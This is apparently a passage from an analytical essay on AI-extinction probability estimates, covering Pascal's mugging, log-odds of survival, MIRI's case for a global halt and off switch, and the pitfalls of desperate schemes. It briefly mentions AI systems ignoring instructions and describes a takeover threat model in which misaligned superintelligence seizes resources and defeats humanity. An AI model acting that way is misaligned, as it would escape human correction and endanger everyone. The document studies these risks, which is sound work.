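Jones told Gilson that people don't have to believe in a 90% chance of disaster before they act, and that large measures are worthwhile "even if the probability is 1%". An advantage of this argument is that people who disagree about whether the risk is 2% or 20% can still agree on anything that is worth doing at 1%.

But the agreement covers only those measures. At 1% it may include safety research, independent tests and a reliable way to shut systems down. It may not include a ten-year pause, because delay would also cause deaths, or spending a sixth of national income. An advocate who says "even 1%" and then asks for a measure justified only at 10% has changed the argument. The 1% also needs support, because the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project put the chance at only 0.12% for this century.

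Jones's 1% is a lower bound he assumes for the sake of argument, whereas Hubinger's ">10%" is a lower bound on what he believes. His actual probability could be 11% or 90%, which correspond to about 900 million and more than seven billion expected deaths. Suppose a policy would halve the risk but is worthwhile only if it removes at least ten percentage points. At 11% it would remove 5.5 points, which is too few, but at 60% it would remove 30. A listener who knows only the bound can't tell whether Hubinger's belief supports the policy.

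Lower bounds are also hard to score. If a forecaster says "more than 10%" about each of 50 events, the forecast fits whether ten happen or all 50 do. People also tend to turn bounds into estimates when they repeat them. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped the "more than". Hinton told the BBC in reply that 10% was not unreasonable, so he agrees with the bound but perhaps not with the belief behind it.

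Quoting a bound can be honest. Hubinger may feel sure that the risk is above 10% but have no settled view beyond that, and a precise 23% would suggest knowledge he doesn't have. But a person with several possible values in mind still has an average, and should use it to make decisions. Saying "about 25%, and I'd be surprised if anyone argued me below 10%" would add only a line and give readers much more information.

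### Pascal's mugging

If a 1% chance of catastrophe is enough to justify urgent action, a one-in-a-billion chance might seem to be enough too. Critics often call the argument a case of Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that Eliezer Yudkowsky named and Nick Bostrom later turned into a story. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon offers to bring you a fantastic reward tomorrow if you hand over your wallet. You think he is almost certainly lying, but however small a chance you give him of keeping his promise, he can name a reward large enough to give the deal a positive expected value. Handing over the wallet seems foolish, so something must be wrong with multiplying tiny probabilities by limitless stakes.

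A probability of 1% is far too large to raise the problem of Pascal's mugging. American regulators who value a life at $10 million will approve a rule that costs $10 a person to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, and this isn't regarded as Pascal's mugging. If a critic believes the true chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a trillion, the disagreement is about the evidence, and the puzzle is irrelevant to it.

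The objection has more force against Δ*p*, which can be tiny even when *p* is 10%. How small Δ*p* can be before the argument fails depends on what *L* includes. Take a programme that costs $1 billion, and value each life at $1 million. If only the 8.2 billion people alive today count, the programme has to lower the risk by at least one in 8.2 million to justify its cost. Counting only these people caps *L*, so nobody can justify a smaller reduction by claiming that more is at stake.

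Adding ten quadrillion people who might live in the future, each valued the same, lowers the minimum risk reduction needed to justify a programme to about one in ten trillion. Nobody could tell whether a programme lowers the risk by that much or raises it by as much. Counting more people increases the estimated benefit or harm without showing which one to expect. People aren't wrong to value future generations, but they should distrust any case that works only by counting them. Jones's baseline and Gowers's figure of eight million don't include future generations.

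An individual's contribution may also look very small. If 10,000 researchers together lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, each lowers it by one in ten million on average. That number is tiny only because it is a share of a larger effort, so this isn't a case of Pascal's mugging. Anyone who rejected every contribution as too small would have to reject the whole project, even though it would save 8.2 million lives in expectation.

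### Who has to explain the number

Narayanan and Kapoor raise an objection that would apply even if the arithmetic were correct. They argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government owes the public an explanation for the burdens it imposes, especially when they are heavy and fall on some people much more than others. One of their examples is a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. By their argument, a forecaster's 10% estimate of catastrophe wouldn't be enough to justify the ban to a developer who lost a business because of it.

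One reply is that doubt about a 10% estimate doesn't automatically favour a lower figure such as 0.1%, which would be no easier to defend. A minister who replaces a firm 10% with equal chances of 1%, 10% and 40% ends up with an average of 17%. Allowing development to continue is also a choice that puts people at risk. Most of them never agreed to it, and the companies haven't explained to them why the risk is acceptable.

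This reply shows that a government shouldn't treat an uncertain risk as zero, but it doesn't meet the demand for an explanation. "We don't know" is still a poor reason to give a citizen for closing their business. A government can do better by publishing the steps of its argument without an overall probability. For example, it can justify a rule that companies must be able to shut down their own systems by citing incidents in which systems ignored instructions, tests that anyone can repeat, and admissions like Hubinger's. People can examine and dispute each of those, which they can't do with someone's private estimate.

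Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour measures that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible, as many safeguards against cyberattacks and faulty systems would. Expensive measures, such as a long international pause, are harder to justify because they make sense only if the risk is substantial. Requiring complete agreement on the risk first would rule them out, since people have argued about it for years without converging. Governments sometimes impose drastic measures without such agreement, as they did with the Covid restrictions, but they usually have to answer to voters afterwards. Voters could not hold them to account in the same way over AI, because none would be left after an extinction and nobody could prove that an unnecessary pause had been unnecessary.

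### Whether exchanging numbers helps

Tim Harford accepts that people need to talk about how to prevent AI from killing everyone, but he doubts that the "ritual exchange of P(doom) estimates" is a good way to begin. His worry is partly about attention. He lists nuclear war, terrorism, financial collapse, climate change and pandemics, and says the most dangerous risks are those people stop watching because they are worrying about something else. That lost attention belongs in *C* in the inequality, but few people who quote a P(doom) count it.

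The events of September only partly support him. Hubinger's 10% figure did start a conversation. Bernie Sanders called senators to a briefing on AI's dangers, and the subject became so prominent while Gowers was writing that he had to throw away his draft and start again. But much of the public argument was about whether Hubinger should have said 10% at all, and much less was about what Anthropic or anyone else should do next.

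Exchanging probability estimates is more useful when each person also has to name an action and estimate the probability with and without it. Ryan Greenblatt did this when he estimated the risk of a takeover under each of his plans. Anyone who disputes his figures will be arguing about Δ*p*, the change in probability that an action causes.

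## Arguing for urgent action from a small chance of keeping control

Some people who think humans will probably lose control of AI also argue for urgent action, because they see a small remaining chance of keeping control. Eliezer Yudkowsky told a New York Times reporter when they first met that there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill the reporter, according to a 2025 profile whose opening Currier (2025) reposted. If the same odds apply to everyone, humanity has a 0.5% chance of survival.

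### Death with Dignity

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced in a forum post that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded, had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". The announcement was an April Fools' joke, but most of the post was serious. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish recalls hearing Yudkowsky say basically all of it at other times.

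Yudkowsky believed that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. He also saw that people who agreed with him would struggle to keep working, since even doubling a tiny chance of survival would leave it tiny. He suggested that they aim instead to help humanity die with more dignity, which he defined as raising its log-odds of survival.

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so every doubling of the odds adds the same amount. A 0.1% chance of survival means odds of 1 to 999. A project that doubles these odds earns one "bit" of dignity, though it raises the chance to only about 0.2%. Ten such projects would multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the chance to 51%. The first would add a tenth of a percentage point and the tenth would add 17 points, but each earns one bit, so early work gets credit for making later work more valuable.

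Log-odds are a poor final goal, though. Suppose someone must choose between a guaranteed 0.5% chance of survival and a coin toss that leads to either 0.1% or 1%. The coin toss is better, because it gives an overall chance of 0.55%. But its average log-odds correspond to a 0.32% chance, so someone who maximised average log-odds would turn it down. When a reader raised this problem, Yudkowsky replied that people should aim to raise the probability itself in the long run, and use log-odds in the short run while the chance is still very low.

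Yudkowsky also warned in the post against planning only for convenient worlds. Someone with no good plan may reason that if alignment is hard, everyone is dead anyway, so they may as well assume it's easy. They may then assume that companies will cooperate and that governments will act in time. If each assumption independently has a 20% chance of being true, there is only a 0.8% chance that the world will be the one they planned for. Yudkowsky thought that a person could reasonably make at most one such assumption, and that people who make them rarely keep count. He wanted people to plan for the world they expected, so that they could benefit if it surprised them.

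Yudkowsky also advised against desperate acts. People who come up with wild schemes tend to brush aside objections by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise, and the schemes usually do harm or waste resources. He saw no point in breaking ethical rules for a plan that wouldn't save the world anyway.

### Playing to your outs

Ladish found the talk of dying demotivating and proposed a different slogan, "playing to your outs". In the card game Magic: The Gathering, an out is a card that would let a losing player win. Suppose a player has 40 cards left to draw from, and two of them would win the game if the player still had the resources to use them. Saving those resources gives a 5% chance of winning on the next draw, while spending them now only delays the loss. Ladish thought playing to your outs was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's, with a healthier attitude.

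Card players know what is in their decks, but several commenters on Ladish's post objected that nobody knows all of humanity's outs, and that a person who plays to the known ones may ruin others without noticing. Suppose there are ten separate ways to survive, each with a 1% chance, and a campaigner knows of two. A plan that doubles the chances of those two and halves the rest lowers the total from 10% to 8%, but to the campaigner it looks like an improvement from 2% to 4%.

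Another commenter doubted that the idea would work for a large group, because 100 people playing to their own outs might get in each other's way. A third pointed out that a plan to do enormous damage is much easier to devise than a plan to solve the problem, so the slogan could do net harm even if it misled only a few readers.

Ladish replied that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and that he worried more about people not looking for good plans. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that Yudkowsky's constant pessimism had hurt their motivation. Ladish also accepted the warning about convenient worlds, but distinguished comfortable assumptions from steps that any successful plan would need. Someone can reasonably work on one such step while thinking the others will probably fail.

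### What the same effort buys at different odds

Suppose some piece of work adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of keeping control, whatever the starting chance. If *P* is the chance of keeping control and *L* is the natural logarithm of the odds, then

d*P*/d*L* = *P*(1 − *P*).

The gain in probability is therefore largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero at both ends. The table shows the effect of adding 0.1 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.105.

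| Chance of keeping control before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.01 |
| 5% | 5.5% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 2.5 |
| 95% | 95.5% | 0.5 |

The same work is worth five times as much to someone who puts the chance of keeping control at 50% as to someone who puts it at 5%. So it's wrong to argue that effort is especially valuable just because the odds are low. Yudkowsky seems to have followed this logic. He wrote in 2022 that he had fought hardest when the chance of survival seemed nearer 50%, and that he was now trying a little less hard.

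If everyone's survival depends on keeping control of AI, raising the chance of keeping it by half a percentage point would save about 41 million lives in expectation. A 5% chance of keeping control therefore doesn't justify giving up.

The formula holds only if effort adds the same amount to the log-odds at any starting chance. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), which sets out this model, points out that people's influence on the log-odds varies enormously between problems and can vary within a single problem. The first hundred researchers on a neglected question might add far more than the next hundred.

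### Worlds that effort can't change

Forethought, a research organisation, gives the example of a campaigner who thinks a bill has an even chance of passing a city council. If the members are undecided, lobbying may well tip the vote. If the mayor has already decided and the members will all follow, lobbying is almost useless, though a campaigner who doesn't know the mayor's decision would still put the chance at 50%.

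A person may be unsure in the same way about the underlying chance of keeping control. In Forethought's model, the average gain from a small effort is proportional to

mean × (1 − mean) − variance,

where the mean and variance describe the person's beliefs about that chance. Someone certain that it is 50% gets 0.25. Someone who thinks it is equally likely to be 10% or 90% gets 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, and someone who thinks it is either 0% or 100% gets nothing. All three would say "50%" if asked for a single figure.

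A simpler model divides the possibilities into three kinds of world. In some, people keep control whatever they do, perhaps because advanced AI is easy to align. In others, they lose it whatever they do. In the rest, the result depends on their actions. Suppose a campaign would raise the chance of keeping control from 40% to 60% in the worlds where actions matter, and have no effect in the other two kinds.

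| Person | Control kept regardless | Control lost regardless | Depends on actions | Chance of control without campaign | Chance with campaign | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 89% | 10% | 5% | 7% | 2 |
| B | 4.8% | 94.7% | 0.5% | 5% | 5.1% | 0.1 |
| C | 46% | 44% | 10% | 50% | 52% | 2 |
| D | 18% | 2% | 80% | 50% | 66% | 16 |

In each case, the campaign's gain is a fifth of the share of worlds where actions matter. The campaign is worth 20 times as much to A as to B, even though both see a 95% chance of losing control. A and C should value it equally, even though they disagree completely about humanity's prospects. Asking any of them for P(doom), or for the chance of keeping control, wouldn't reveal how much good they thought the campaign could do.

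That share is hard to estimate directly, but for research there is a way to start. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose ideas led to Forethought's model, has written about problems so unfamiliar that nobody knows even roughly how difficult they are. One sign of such a problem is that we shouldn't assign more than a 30% probability to any tenfold range of difficulty. If controlling superintelligence is like this, a tenfold increase in research would turn failure into success in at most 30% of cases. Doubling research would do so in at most about 9%, if the probability is spread evenly within the range on a logarithmic scale.

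Forethought also gives reasons to doubt that humanity's survival is already settled. Close calls with nuclear weapons suggest that it isn't guaranteed, and the possibility of stopping near today's level of technology suggests that it isn't hopeless. Forethought estimated that uncertainty about whether a surviving humanity will flourish reduces the value of working to help it flourish by about 60%, rather than eliminating it, and guessed that the reduction for work on survival is smaller.

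### The case for a halt

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, want the whole world to stop developing superintelligence. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) explains why. AI won't stop improving at the human level, and a system that can carry out long, complex projects will pursue goals persistently. Current training methods shape a system's behavior but don't reliably give it the goals its developers intended. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals would have reasons to take resources and remove rivals, and would be able to defeat humanity.

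MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively soon. Their argument for urgent action depends on that condition, because they think such a response could still prevent extinction.

MIRI doesn't expect a large research programme to be enough to keep control. Developers can normally learn from failures, but they might not get another chance after the first failure with a system able to take over. MIRI also thinks too few people can tell a safe proposal from a deadly one, so a well-funded programme would probably choose badly. The work might take several generations of researchers.

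MIRI (2025) also argues that putting the most responsible people in charge would not help. It concludes that even if all development were banned except a single project under tight international controls, by far the most likely outcome would still be that everyone dies. Its first priority is therefore an "off switch", which would require governments to track the necessary hardware, confine advanced AI work to a few monitored sites, and agree in advance on who could order a shutdown and how. MIRI hopes that people who reject a full ban will support this because it would also help with smaller accidents.

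A halt differs from research that adds 0.1 to the log-odds of keeping control. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 5% chance of keeping control if development continues and a 65% chance if the world halts it for long enough. Someone with more moderate views puts these chances at 50% and 80%. Each can either do that research or join a campaign that makes a halt one percentage point more likely.

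| | Gain from the campaign, in points | Gain from the research, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Moderate | 0.3 | 2.5 |

The pessimist should choose the campaign and the moderate should choose the research, even though they agree about what each would achieve. But the pessimist's preference is sensitive to how much the campaign raises the chance of a halt. If it raised that chance by only 0.1 points, the campaign would gain 0.06 points and the research would be much better. MIRI admits that a worldwide halt is "a large ask".

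A critic on the blog Bayesian Investor fears superintelligence but rejects MIRI's suggestion that it would follow almost inevitably from human-level AI. The critic also predicts that halting development will become easier. If so, it might be better to build the off switch now and use it later. MIRI expects halting to become harder, because economies will come to depend on AI and nobody can say in advance when it will be too late.

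### Different odds, similar demands

Some people who aren't pessimists also want a pause. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that superhuman AI kills everyone at about 50%. This rough estimate reflects his view that several fundamental disagreements about AI remain open, and he doesn't expect anyone to settle them before it is too late to change course. He thinks actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and wants to pause development now.

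The moderate in the table preferred research at the same odds. One possible explanation is that Irving's 50% comes from not knowing which kind of world we are in. In an extreme case, there is an even chance that current methods will keep AI under control and an even chance that they are bound to fail. A little more work on those methods would achieve nothing, but a pause long enough to find better ones could prevent failure in the second case. Forethought's penalty for uncertainty applies to small nudges, not to a long pause.

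Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks superintelligence may well arrive by early 2028 unless something slows it down. Jurkovic believes that in many of the scenarios where the leading company fails to solve alignment in time, only a pause or a drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months would avoid catastrophe. Jurkovic advises people without technical skills to press AI companies or the Californian government for a pause or slowdown, and to lobby Washington if a much worse AI incident occurs. Some researchers should still work on alignment and control, in Jurkovic's view, in case no pause comes. But a five-year research project can't help if superintelligence arrives in two years, so a pause may be needed to make such research worthwhile.

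Others see similar risks and reach milder conclusions, or the opposite one. Gowers, who is openly unsure how worried to be, supports mathematical research on safety. Elon Musk puts the chance of AI ending humanity at up to 20% and thinks people should explore the technology anyway, according to Windows Central's *Will AI end humanity?*

### Yampolskiy's near-certainty

Roman Yampolskiy's estimates of doom are the most extreme. Besides the 99.99% quoted earlier, he has given 99.9%, as Windows Central reports, and 99.999999%, according to TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)*. All three make doom almost certain, but they imply very different chances of survival. Adding 0.1 to the log-odds of survival would save about 860,000 expected lives at 99.9% and about nine at 99.999999%.

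His reasoning leads him to give up on controlling superintelligence. In The Great Simplification's podcast episode *Don't Build Gods*, he says that safe general superintelligence is mathematically impossible. In another interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he urges developers to turn to narrow AI, which does particular jobs, before general superintelligence arrives.

That advice makes sense if his near-certainty of doom assumes that someone builds superintelligence. Suppose there is a 99.9% chance of doom if anyone builds it and a 30% chance that nobody does. The overall chance of doom is then about 70%, and lowering the chance that someone builds it by one percentage point lowers the chance of doom by almost one point. If 99.9% is instead the overall figure, he must also think that someone will almost certainly build it, and his advice has almost no chance of success.

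According to Windows Central, one of his reasons is that safety would require complex software with no bugs for a century. A constant 6.7% yearly chance of a fatal bug produces a 99.9% risk over 100 years, and 17% a year produces 99.999999%. But both calculations assume that the yearly risk never falls. If there is even a 1% chance that people soon make it negligible, the total can't be much above 99%.

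A mathematical proof wouldn't remove this kind of doubt, because its assumptions might not describe the systems people build. A proof that nobody can guarantee control also wouldn't show that control will fail. Nearly all flights land safely, even though airlines can't guarantee that any particular flight will.

Yudkowsky has a partial answer to the charge of overconfidence. He accepts that he may be wrong about something fundamental, but says that engineers who misunderstand rocketry don't usually find that their rocket flies better than planned. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a pessimist's whole picture of AI is wrong, with a 5% chance of survival if it is wrong and none if it is right. The overall chance of survival is then 0.5%, which matches Yudkowsky's 99.5% chance of death. If being wrong instead meant a 50% chance of survival, the overall chance would be 5%. So Yudkowsky's figure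 allows for some doubt about his theory, but only if most ways of being wrong also end badly. For a 99.999999% chance of death, still assuming a 5% chance of survival if the pessimist is wrong, the chance of being wrong would have to be about one in five million.

Near-certainty also needs strong support for every step of the argument. If there are five necessary steps, each must be about 99.8% likely for the conclusion to be 99% likely. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier complains that some premises in Yudkowsky and Soares's book aren't fully explained, which is a bigger problem for a claim of 99% than for one of 60%. Soares now puts the claim more cautiously than the book's title does, saying in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026) that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, everyone dying is the "most likely outcome".

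### Despair and self-fulfilling forecasts

A forecast of near-certain death can make people give up, as Ladish's story about the alignment researcher suggests, but it doesn't have to. In September 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien celebrated "still being alive and fighting" by giving away 1,000 copies of the book (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*). We can't tell from a few anecdotes which reaction is more common.

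In *Against Desperation*, Seru (2026) objects to the belief behind the despair, that nearly everything of value lies in a small and shrinking set of futures. Seru doesn't expect a meaningful pause and thinks powerful AI probably won't be aligned the way developers want, but that humans might still flourish alongside it. If so, the three-world model leaves out the possibility that people who are bound to lose control may still influence how well they live afterwards, for instance by treating AI systems less like enemies now. But they would be hoping for good treatment from machines they couldn't correct, so this possibility doesn't make a controllable outcome any more likely.

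Pessimism might also bring about the outcome it predicts. An episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking with Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, discusses whether resignation is part of the danger. Suppose two governments will each halt AI development only if they think the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. Neither will halt if both believe a forecast that puts the other's chance of halting at 5%, but both will if they believe one that puts it at 90%. Either forecast would look right afterward, so accuracy can't be a reason to choose one over the other.

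Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving conditional figures, such as the chance of keeping control if both governments halt and if neither does. MIRI's "above 90%" is conditional in this way. Yudkowsky rejects another remedy, quoting a more hopeful number than one believes. He argues that if good people lied about the odds, they would find it harder to work together, and nobody could learn anything from what they said.

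### When there seems to be nothing to lose

Someone who thinks survival is very unlikely may be willing to try almost anything. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of survival at 1% and thinks of a reckless scheme with a 12% chance of working. If it works, the chance of survival rises to 10%, and if it fails, everyone dies. The overall chance of survival with the scheme is 1.2%, so it looks slightly better than doing nothing.

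Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the pessimist is wrong and that the chance of survival without the scheme is really 30%. In that case success would raise it to 40%, and failure would still kill everyone. The overall chances are

without the scheme: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%

with the scheme: 0.12 × (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40%) = 1.6%.

With modest doubt about the pessimist's judgement, an act that seemed to slightly improve the chance of keeping control instead removes more than half of what remains. Most of that chance comes from worlds where things are better than the pessimist believes, and a reckless act would do the most damage there. This is easy to miss in the three-world model, because the category "control kept whatever people do" covers only what people ordinarily do. Starting a war to stop an AI project could cause a disaster in a world that would otherwise have been safe.

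Yudkowsky also distrusts the 12%. He wrote that in an unfamiliar field, a scheme that seems to have a 40% chance of working actually has none, because its inventor hasn't thought of most of what will go wrong. That is an exaggeration, but anyone desperate enough to consider such a scheme is probably a poor judge of its chances.
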